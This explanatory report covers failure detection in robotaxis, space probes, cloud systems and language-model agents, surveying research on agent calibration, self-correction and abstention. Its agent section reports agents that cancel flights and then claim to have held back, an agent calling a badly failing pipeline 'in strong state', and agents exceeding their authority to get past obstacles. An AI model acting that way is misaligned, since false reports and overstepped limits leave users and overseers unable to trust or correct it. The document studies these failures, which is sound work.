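On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car without passengers and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but had to stop in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

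Koopman assembled a timeline from the published investigation. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the car's software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, and braking at once would still avoid her |
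| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h, and the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 | A slipping wheel puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

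The pull-over was a fallback that worked as designed, but the software had misjudged the collision. After a collision, the software estimated what the car had hit, which part of the car had made contact and how severe the impact was, and chose a response based on those estimates. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car would pull out of traffic after many collisions but stay where it was after others. It should have stayed in this case. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software was wrong about the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her and the car's own position.

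Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the collision, and the car was not in a degraded state beforehand. Like the healthy rover that sets out with too little charge, the car failed without a fault, so monitors that look for broken components could not have given a warning.

Two cruder checks did help. The car braked before the impact because its software detected something in the road ahead, even though it no longer recognised a pedestrian. Later, the woman's body held back the left front wheel, which began to spin. The software did not identify the cause, but it detected that the car was not moving as it should and stopped it. Without this second check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

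### Why the car did not wait for advice

Cruise's remote helpers in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. By then it was already pulling over, because it had started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for the helpers' advice.

Comparing the possible harms supports this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that standing in the lane for a minute does 5 points of harm and moving with a person under the car does 10,000. If a helper can tell whether someone is there, waiting a minute for the answer is worthwhile when the probability of a person under the car exceeds 5/10,000, or 1 in 2,000. The car had just hit something that its software treated as a possible pedestrian. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

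People in San Francisco had fiercely criticised Cruise because its cars kept stopping and blocking traffic. Koopman speculates that this criticism may have led the company to design its cars to clear the road quickly.

Contact with helpers did not ensure a good response either. Some of them had seen the woman on the car's hood, but their report led Cruise to first record the accident as a minor collision. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did.

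Cruise recalled all 950 copies of the software and changed it so that a car would stay put in the same situation. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5, and road testing on that scale could easily have missed the problem. The update corrects the response to this kind of collision, but it does not show how the cars would handle another unfamiliar one.

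The evidence has limits because Cruise commissioned both reports and blacked out parts of Exponent's. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports present the company as favourably as possible.

### The night the traffic lights went out

Two years later, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, caused trouble in the same city by waiting. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and many traffic lights went dark.

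According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the 20 December outage, the company's cars could handle a dark traffic signal by treating it as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car would sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm its decision. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages. That night, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some stood still while they waited, which added to the congestion.

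The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is about one for every four or five dark traffic signals the cars crossed, although some of the stops may have happened elsewhere. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

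SFCTA describes the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts Waymo's entire Bay Area fleet at just over 800, so many cars must have stopped more than once.

The city also had trouble reaching the company. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reconstructs the evening from the mayor's text messages. At 4 p.m., Waymo said it was still carrying passengers. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor wrote to the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine. Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. the chief executive told the mayor that all the locations he had reported were clear.

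Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the problems began. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo disclosed that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for all its cars worldwide. Its fleet at the time of the outage had more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each helper.

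CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a competing explanation, reporting that the mobile phone network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Extra helpers would be no use to a car that could not reach them. The backlog probably explains much of the delay, since Waymo also told the hearing that a surge of requests had slowed its responses. Lost connections may have made the delay worse.

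Smith raised two further possibilities before Waymo published its account. The cars' software may have rejected the helpers' suggestions as unsafe, or Waymo may have had a poor system for deciding which car to help first. Pictures from that night showed robotaxis blocking one another. If car A cannot move until car B does, answering A's request first achieves nothing, so a system that treats each request separately can waste much of the helpers' time.

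### Why the requests arrived together

A rule that is sensible for one car can fail for a fleet, as this example with invented numbers shows. A company has 800 cars, and each asks for confirmation at one in four dark signals. Normally, each car meets a dark signal once every 100 hours, so the fleet meets 8 an hour and sends 2 requests. The company has 20 helpers, who each spend two minutes on a request. Together they can handle 600 requests an hour, 300 times the normal demand.

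If requests for help were independent of one another, a fleet that averages 2 an hour would send more than 10 in one hour only about once in 14 years. A planner who assumed independence would therefore think 20 helpers were far more than necessary.

Then the power fails across the city, and each car meets ten dark signals an hour. The fleet now sends 2,000 requests an hour, more than three times what the helpers can clear. Each car's software works as well as before, and each car still asks for help at only one dark signal in four. But the power failure affects all the cars at once, so their requests arrive together.

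The backlog grows quickly at first and then levels off, because a waiting car meets no new signals. Each moving car sends 2.5 requests an hour, so 240 moving cars keep the helpers fully occupied while the other 560 stand still. The average wait is then 560/600 of an hour, or 56 minutes. About 190 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and about 400 after half an hour.

The company could double its helpers or halve the share of signals at which a car asks. Neither would be enough:

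| Measure (invented numbers) | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 56 minutes |
| Cars ask at one signal in eight | 320 | 32 minutes |
| 40 helpers instead of 20 | 320 | 16 minutes |

In the earlier cost comparison, asking was worthwhile only if the answer came within nine minutes. By that standard, the cars should cross without advice in all three cases, but a car can apply the standard only if the company tells it how long the queue is.

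The common cause also makes a better remedy possible. The cars all send much the same request, so one person could answer it for the whole fleet. Waymo is taking this approach by updating its cars with information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The company in the example could also withdraw 600 of its 800 cars at the start of the outage. The remaining 200 would send 500 requests an hour, which 20 helpers can clear.

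Designers can prepare a response to a known problem in advance, as Waymo now has for power cuts. An earthquake might confront each car with a different obstacle and damage the phone network, in which case no single response would work for every car. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, who heads an autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, rejected the idea that the outage was too unusual to plan for. She said it was "not an edge case", since California often loses power.

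### More stalled cars and new rules in 2026

On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving San Francisco's fireworks caused another traffic jam. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some Waymo cars apparently ran out of charge while they crawled or waited, and stopped in the road. Waymo's staff and the local authorities took several hours to clear them.

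Another weakness of waiting as a fallback is that it uses energy, and a car needs some in reserve to get out of the way. A rule could make each car leave the road while it still has enough charge to do so, without any need to diagnose the traffic jam. But hundreds of cars might then look for parking at the same time, so even this rule needs coordination across the fleet.

California had tightened its regulations shortly before. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state motor vehicle department's new rules on 28 April, and Digital Policy Alert lists the emergency provisions as in force since 1 July, three days before the fireworks. The main requirements on fallbacks and remote help are:

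- Companies must answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, with staff who know the situation of the car concerned.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the message.
- Remote helpers must have training and a driving licence, and must be able to immobilise a car or bring it to a controlled stop.
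- Companies must describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, and how a car comes to a controlled stop if a failure prevents it from doing so.
- Companies must report "immobilisations", including how long the car stood, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once.

The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet or the places, hours and weather in which it operates. Previously, its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. A limit on fleet size addresses the backlog directly, since fewer cars send fewer requests.

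The reporting rule covers immobilisations, which the California State Assembly's summary defines as stops in a traffic lane after which someone must retrieve the car or drive it. A car that blocks an intersection for 20 minutes, gets its answer and drives on does not seem to count. Of the 1,593 long stops during the outage, only the 63 or more that ended in retrieval clearly fit the definition. The 30-second limit applies to calls from the emergency services, not to requests from the cars, and the department's announcement mentions no minimum number of helpers per car.

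Outsiders can hardly judge whether a company has enough helpers if it does not disclose the figures. In January, Waymo's lawyer refused to tell the state's regulators how many cars had stalled and called the number a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). In March, the company would not disclose its ratio of helpers to cars or say when it would have more capacity.

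Cummings and Koopman told Reuters, in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail, that they want regulators to require additional permits once a fleet grows beyond a certain size. Companies would have to show they could handle a large-scale failure, and Cummings wants backup remote operations for such cases. Koopman has proposed practice drills at Waymo's test sites with city officials present.

After the July traffic jam, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for standards on driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. By August, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are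 its glitches* (2026) reported that the company's cars kept meeting situations for which they had no scripted response.

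## Do AI agents built on language models know when they are failing?

AI agents built on language models normally face situations for which no one has scripted a response. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, editing a file or cancelling a flight, reads the result and chooses the next action. It takes instructions in ordinary words and works with software, websites and documents that its developers have never seen and that other people may change at any time.

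*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the situations in which an agent should hold back into eight kinds. Before it starts, the agent may find that the request lacks a detail, is ambiguous, contradicts itself, involves very high stakes or needs a tool the agent does not have. During the work, a tool may fail, two sources may disagree or a new risk may appear.

The agent also has no component model for a program like Livingstone to search. Its main part is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can list that network's failed modes as engineers do for a valve. The agent can also misunderstand a request without any part having broken. Researchers therefore usually ask the language model itself how the task is going. But the same network does the work and judges it, so one misunderstanding can cause errors in both.

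Recent studies measure how well agents predict success before a task, how their confidence changes during it, how well they judge the finished work, and whether they stop or ask when they should.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if the probabilities of success it states match how often it succeeds. For example, it should complete 80 per cent of the tasks it gives an 80 per cent chance of completing.

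Suppose an agent predicts an 80 per cent chance of success on each of 20 tasks and completes 10 of them. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If a success earns $1 and a failure costs $2, its predictions imply an average profit of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = $0.40 per task, or $8 in total. In fact it earns $10 and loses $20, a net loss of $10, so it would have done better to decline every task.

Subtracting 30 points from every estimate would make the agent well calibrated, but the estimates still would not show its user which ten tasks it will fail. For that, the agent needs discrimination, the ability to give higher estimates to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail. An agent that predicts 90 per cent for every task it goes on to complete and 80 per cent for every task it fails is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, so its user could reject everything below 85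 per cent. The usual measure of discrimination, also used in the tests of SAFE, is ROC-AUC, on which guessing scores 50.

### Predicting success before a task

Early results were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before giving one. These models did well on familiar kinds of question but were less well calibrated on new ones.

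*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, are better calibrated than ordinary models, and that their calibration improves as the chain unfolds. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the researchers showed them three examples of such reasoning.

Answering a question takes a single step, while an agent's task can take dozens, any of which can go wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with single-step tasks. They asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those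 they would fail. The Claude models became less overconfident as their general ability increased, but the GPT and Llama models did not. The researchers had to switch off extended reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task while estimating its chances.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks. Agents had to fix 100 problems in real software. Fixes in this collection change an average of 107 lines across four files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. The table gives the average estimates.

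| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

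Before the task, GPT overestimated its chances of success by 35 points, Gemini by 77 and Claude by 37. Gemini's estimates were so close to 100 per cent that they hardly differed from task to task. The ROC-AUC, where 50 is chance, was 62 for GPT, 53 for Gemini and 64 for Claude.

A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much. In 87 per cent of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the task about whether the agent would succeed, but only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were correct.

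### Do agents learn from their failures?

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models become more careful about accepting tasks after failing at several. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model could see all its earlier results, and it estimated its chance of success before accepting or declining. Half of the contracts were beyond the model's ability, so on average it would earn nothing by accepting all of them and $4.50 by accepting only those it could complete.

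Across 512 such sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed close to zero. Every model's predictions still averaged above 50 per cent, even though half of the tasks were impossible for it.

The successful models mainly became more cautious, because a small drop in confidence led them to decline many more contracts. They did not become much better at recognising which tasks they could do. All the models decided fairly rationally given their own estimates, so the poor decisions came from the estimates. The choice may have been easier than in ordinary work, since the researchers used only tasks that the original models had either all solved or all failed.

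Overconfidence likewise leads an agent to underestimate its risk of failure and go ahead when it should ask for help.

### Confidence during the work

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's estimate to improve as it learned more about the task. They gave ten models 499 software problems from the SWE-bench Verified collection, allowed up to 70 actions per problem, and asked for a new estimate after every action.

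All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models were best at telling success from failure early in a task, when their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete. Later, their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, which cancelled the gain. Most OpenAI models, by contrast, got better at distinguishing the two as they worked. The four reasoning configurations did no better than the others, so the benefit of slow reasoning for answering questions did not extend to these longer tasks.

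In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, average confidence fell during the task, from 58 per cent to 17 per cent for Claude and from 67 to 47 per cent for GPT. It fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and for Claude slightly more in the successful ones. A company that stopped every run in which Claude's estimate dropped below 30 per cent would therefore lose some runs that would have succeeded as well as ones that would have failed.

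Several differences between the studies could explain the opposite trends. In the first study, the model doing the work estimated its own chances of success, while in the second, a separate agent examined the record of the work so far. The second study also used harder tasks and newer models. Neither study found that doubt during the work was a reliable sign of failure.

Agents can also ignore clear evidence. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, describes a run in which the agent had to improve a method for reusing past experience in machine learning. The agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. It made optimistic remarks after changing the code or starting new jobs, not after measuring results. When results were poor, agents in this test tended to blame the settings or too little training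 time instead of questioning their approach.

A progress checker like those on the maze robot could have caught this failure with a single comparison, but it needs a numerical measure of progress, which many office or research tasks lack.

### Judging the finished work

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude's average estimate of the chance of success rose from 17 per cent late in the task to 61 per cent after it. The reviewer of the finished work saw the proposed changes but not how difficult they had been to produce. The researchers suspect that a plausible solution draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent that had seen only the problem gave a 45 per cent chance of success and correctly named the main risk, a technical detail it could not look up. The reviewer that saw the solution found its logic sound and gave it an 82 per cent chance, but the solution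 failed.

All three models were slightly worse at telling success from failure when they reviewed the finished work than when they predicted the outcome beforehand. The differences are too small to be certain with 100 tasks, of which Gemini completed only 22.

The researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs instead of checking whether the solution was correct. One task was to add an identifier to a library website's search results. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line change sensible and estimated an 85 per cent chance that it was correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later part of the program would still omit the identifier, and estimated 25 per cent. Across all models, the share of failed solutions that received an estimate of 70 per cent or more fell from 72 to 45 per cent. The cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

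Part of this improvement comes from a general drop in the estimates. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successful solutions and 12 points for failed ones, so the new instruction made it less confident but no better at telling the two apart. A statistical correction of its ordinary estimates would have improved its calibration more, with little effort. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failed solutions than for successful ones, as they should with a better review, but this difference could be due to chance.

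### Why rereading is a weak form of correction

An agent that recognises an error can try to correct it. In 2023, many researchers hoped that language models could improve their answers just by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that these reviews usually lowered accuracy. GPT-4 solved 95.5 per cent of a sample of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, 91.5 per cent after one review and 89 per cent after two. GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent.

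Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent, but it fell to 74.7 per cent when the model reviewed its work twice without that information.

An outside test can raise a model's score without making the model any better at repairing wrong answers, because the test shows which answers to leave alone. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. When it reviews them all by itself, it repairs 30 per cent of the wrong answers but spoils 10 per cent of the right ones. It gains 6 answers and loses 8, which leaves 78. If an outside test identifies the 20 wrong answers and the model revises only those, it gains the same 6 and loses none, which gives 86.

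A failing software test also provides information that rereading the code cannot, because the test runs the program and its result does not depend on the model's interpretation of the code. In the library example, a test that requested the new identifier would have failed however sensible the change looked. The reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues could read files but not run tests, so the results measure how well agents judge by reading, and agents that can run tests should do better.

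Tests cover only what someone thought to check. If the agent misunderstands the request and writes the tests itself, they may contain the same mistake as the program.

Sampling more answers from a language model can improve accuracy more than having copies of the model criticise each other's answers. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate mathematics problems for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem and got 83 per cent of the problems right. Generating nine separate answers to each problem and taking the most common one got 88.2 per cent right.

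### The blind spot for one's own errors

Huang and colleagues could not tell whether a model missed an error because it lacked the knowledge to catch it or because it failed to use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated the two explanations by planting the same error in two places. The model corrects the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it comes from the user, but not when it appears at the start of the model's own reply.

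Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

If a model reaches the right answer in 80 per cent of cases when the error is the user's but only 28 per cent when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 openly available models without special reasoning training.

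The blind spot seems to come largely from the training examples. Ordinary collections of model answers rarely include someone making a mistake and then correcting it. At least half of these examples contain no words such as "wait" or "hold on". The typical example has 30 such words in one large collection produced by reasoning models and 170 in another. Additional training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent without any training.

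The main change since 2023 is that developers now train reasoning models on text full of corrections, and these models often recheck a step before they answer. Planted errors are easier to study than natural ones, but Tsui tested natural ones by taking mistakes that models had made themselves and presenting them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may not have known the right answers to the rest, in which case rereading would not have helped.

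### Can a model observe its own internal state?

All these estimates come from text that the model reads and writes. A model that could observe its own internal activity might have a more direct measure of its condition, closer to what a temperature sensor provides for a motor.

A plausible description of that activity is not evidence that a model can detect it, because models have learned from human writing how people talk about their thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore changed a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and had access to their internal activity. For example, he recorded a model's activity while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted the activity for a comparison text to get a pattern for "all capitals". He added this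 pattern to the model's activity during a new conversation.

A model's report counts as introspection only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and is not inferred from words the model has already written. The model should also register that it has the thought, rather than just output the word for it. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that this last condition is met.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested, noticed and correctly named the added concept in only about 20 per cent of trials, even with the most suitable strength and layer of the network. Other details in their reports, such as how the thought felt, may be made up.

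In a second experiment, closer to error detection, Lindsey put an unsuitable word, "bread", into the model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently compared what it had written with what it had been about to write. Something like this might help an agent recognise an action it did not intend, but it would not reveal a mistake in which the agent did what it intended.

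Other researchers have used similar tests. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they add a concept in half of the trials and tell the model that they do this. The trials without an added concept are needed because a model that always reported one would otherwise seem to detect every one. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a model's answer can fail to reflect what its network has detected. The researchers added a concept while the model processed an earlier text, removed it and then asked the model about it. The most likely answer was "no" in every case, but the middle layers of the network still showed signs of detection.

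Reading those layers with a separate program, as SAFE does for a robot policy, could therefore be more useful than asking the model. So far, these experiments show that models can sometimes detect an artificial disturbance, but none tested whether a model can detect that its plan for a task is failing.

### Choosing to stop or ask

An agent does not need to know its exact chance of success if it stops in the right situations. To test whether agents do this, Liu and colleagues wrote software that generated 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should go ahead with one but refuse or ask a question in the other. For example, an agent is asked to summarise the approved 2024 version of a document, but in the second task the official register lists the 2025 version as the approved one. An agent passes only if it handles both tasks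 correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random choice gives at most 25 per cent.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5 per cent of the pairs, while the average was 45.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 per cent. Gemini correctly handled 90.5 per cent of the tasks that it should carry out and 65.4 per cent of those on which it should hold back. Claude correctly handled 76.5 and 79 per cent respectively, and was the only model that was better at holding back than at acting.

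Agents recognised a missing tool fairly well but did poorly when sources disagreed, where they passed only 28 per cent of the pairs on average. They were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. The tasks on which agents should have held back ended in four ways:

- In 59.9 per cent of runs, the agent held back and explained why or asked a question.
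- In 17.8 per cent, it took no harmful action but gave the user no clear sign that anything was wrong.
- In 19.7 per cent, it went ahead as if nothing were wrong.
- In 2.6 per cent, it acted and then claimed to have held back.

The last outcome is rare but especially dangerous. Several agents cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. This would have left the user without a flight, even though the agent's message sounded cautious.

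When a problem appeared during the work, 74 per cent of the agents' failures to hold back came after a tool had already returned the evidence they needed. In MAPE-K terms, monitoring had worked but the analysis had not led to a change of plan, so better sensors or more data would not have prevented these failures.

The test has limitations. One language model generated the tasks and another judged the replies, though three people who checked a sample of 100 pairs considered at least 94 per cent well designed. Each agent tried each task only once. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so later ones may do better, but greater ability alone does not seem to be enough. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back.

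In everyday use, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder. This doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. An agent could ask many questions about matters of taste and still delete the wrong file without asking.

OpenAI's agents still depend on people in many long tasks. The company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the work its own researchers give to agents. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure does not distinguish between questions from the agent and corrections by a researcher who noticed a problem. But a company that counted only completed tasks would overestimate what its agents can do alone.

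In 2026, agents sometimes exceeded their authority to get around an obstacle when they should have stopped. An agent that has to cope with the unexpected therefore also needs firm limits on what it may do.

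## What if the self-managing software is itself faulty or under attack?

Limits on what an agent may do work only if the software that enforces them works. The same is true of every monitor, diagnostic program and fallback in a self-managing machine. Designers can add a second monitor to watch the first, but every added monitor can also fail. Bellman and colleagues face this problem when they consider what a self-aware machine could guarantee about its behaviour. The machine would have to check its own self-awareness, and they question whether designers can define that check in advance if the machine's abilities change with experience.

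What monitors share with the controller and each other often matters more than how many there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's controller makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000, and a monitor misses 1 per cent of such mistakes. If the two fail independently, a mistake gets through on one trip in 100,000. But if half of the controller's mistakes come from a faulty distance sensor that the monitor also uses, the monitor misses all of those, and a mistake gets through on about one trip in 2,000. A second monitor that relies on the same sensor would barely help. Shared maps, code or assumptions have the same effect. For instance, a monitor built from the lunar rover's own model would also lack any information about brakes.

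### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent, the program that handled simulated faults on the Deep Space 1 probe, also had a real fault. According to *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, the program took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May 1999, and achieved 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives. At 7 a.m. on Tuesday, engineers noticed that it had not carried out a command. The executive, the part that turned schedules into commands, had stopped, although the spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were working normally.

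The executive ran several tasks at once. A task with nothing to do would sleep until another task signalled an event. A signal might arrive while the task was still busy, so each event had a counter that went up with every signal. Before going to sleep, the task compared the counter with the last value it had recorded, and it stayed awake if the two differed. The error lay in the short gap between the comparison and the sleep:

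1. Task A finds the counter unchanged, so it is about to sleep.
2. Task B signals an event, and the counter goes up.
3. Task A goes to sleep anyway, because it has already made its comparison.
4. Task B waits for a signal that A sends only when it is awake.

Each task then waits forever for the other, which programmers call a deadlock. The fix is to put the comparison and the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that no other task can interrupt.

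The engineers found the error by late Tuesday afternoon. They then wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it needed more testing and the error was very unlikely to recur. A six-hour run on Friday achieved the remaining objectives. A fault in Remote Agent could not easily endanger the spacecraft, because a single command from the ground or from the ordinary fault protection would switch off the whole experiment.

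Two years earlier, in the spring of 1997, Havelund's group at NASA had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive. They used a model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a simplified model. The error was in a monitor, a small program that slept until something changed and then checked whether the conditions that the running tasks needed still held on board. Because of the gap, the monitor could stay asleep when an inconsistency it was meant to detect occurred.

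The analysis found five errors. Each check took at most 20 seconds and covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states, but the researchers needed about 12 person-weeks to turn 3,000 lines of the program into a 500-line model. They wanted to evaluate the method. Checking all of Remote Agent was not their task, and they lacked the resources to do it. After the analysis ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight, repeating one of the errors the analysis had found.

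More than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight testbed never produced the deadlock, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. If the error had occurred at random once every 100 hours on average, it would still have had a 5 per cent chance of staying hidden for 300 hours, and an 18 per cent chance of appearing in the first 20 hours of flight. This calculation also assumes that the flight resembled the tests, but Havelund and colleagues point out that task timing is very sensitive to the other programs running on the computer, and that the testers had not anticipated the conditions in which the deadlock occurred.

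After the flight, the group spent a weekend looking for the error without contact with the team that had already found it. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others built a model of these lines with no hint about the error, and by Sunday morning the model checker had reported the deadlock. Members of both subgroups recognised the pattern from 1997, which made the search much easier.

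### An empty record at Amazon

A similar gap between a check and an action disabled part of the internet 26 years later. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, and DynamoDB is one of its databases. Other computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. DynamoDB's addresses change constantly as AWS adds capacity or machines fail, so software manages them.

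AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a system in which a program called the Planner monitors the machines that distribute traffic and regularly writes a new plan, listing the machines to use and each one's share of the work. Programs called Enactors install the plan. Three Enactors run independently in separate zones so that losing one does not stop the updates.

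An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the plan already in use. On the night of 19 October 2025, one Enactor met unusually long delays after making this check:

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | DynamoDB's address record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that its plan is newer, then gets held up | Not yet involved | Earlier plan |
| 2 | Keeps retrying | Installs a much newer plan | Newest plan |
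| 3 | Overwrites the record with its old plan | Begins to delete old plans | Old plan |
| 4 | Has finished with this record | Deletes the old plan | Empty |

The check in step 1 was correct when the Enactor made it, but was out of date by step 3. The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in AWS's northern Virginia region. It also left the management system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could install another plan, so people had to repair the record by hand. Running three Enactors protects against the failure of any one of them, but here none had broken down, and the trouble came from how two of them interacted.

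The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but other services had trouble until the following afternoon. Several of the programs that normally keep AWS running prolonged the outage:

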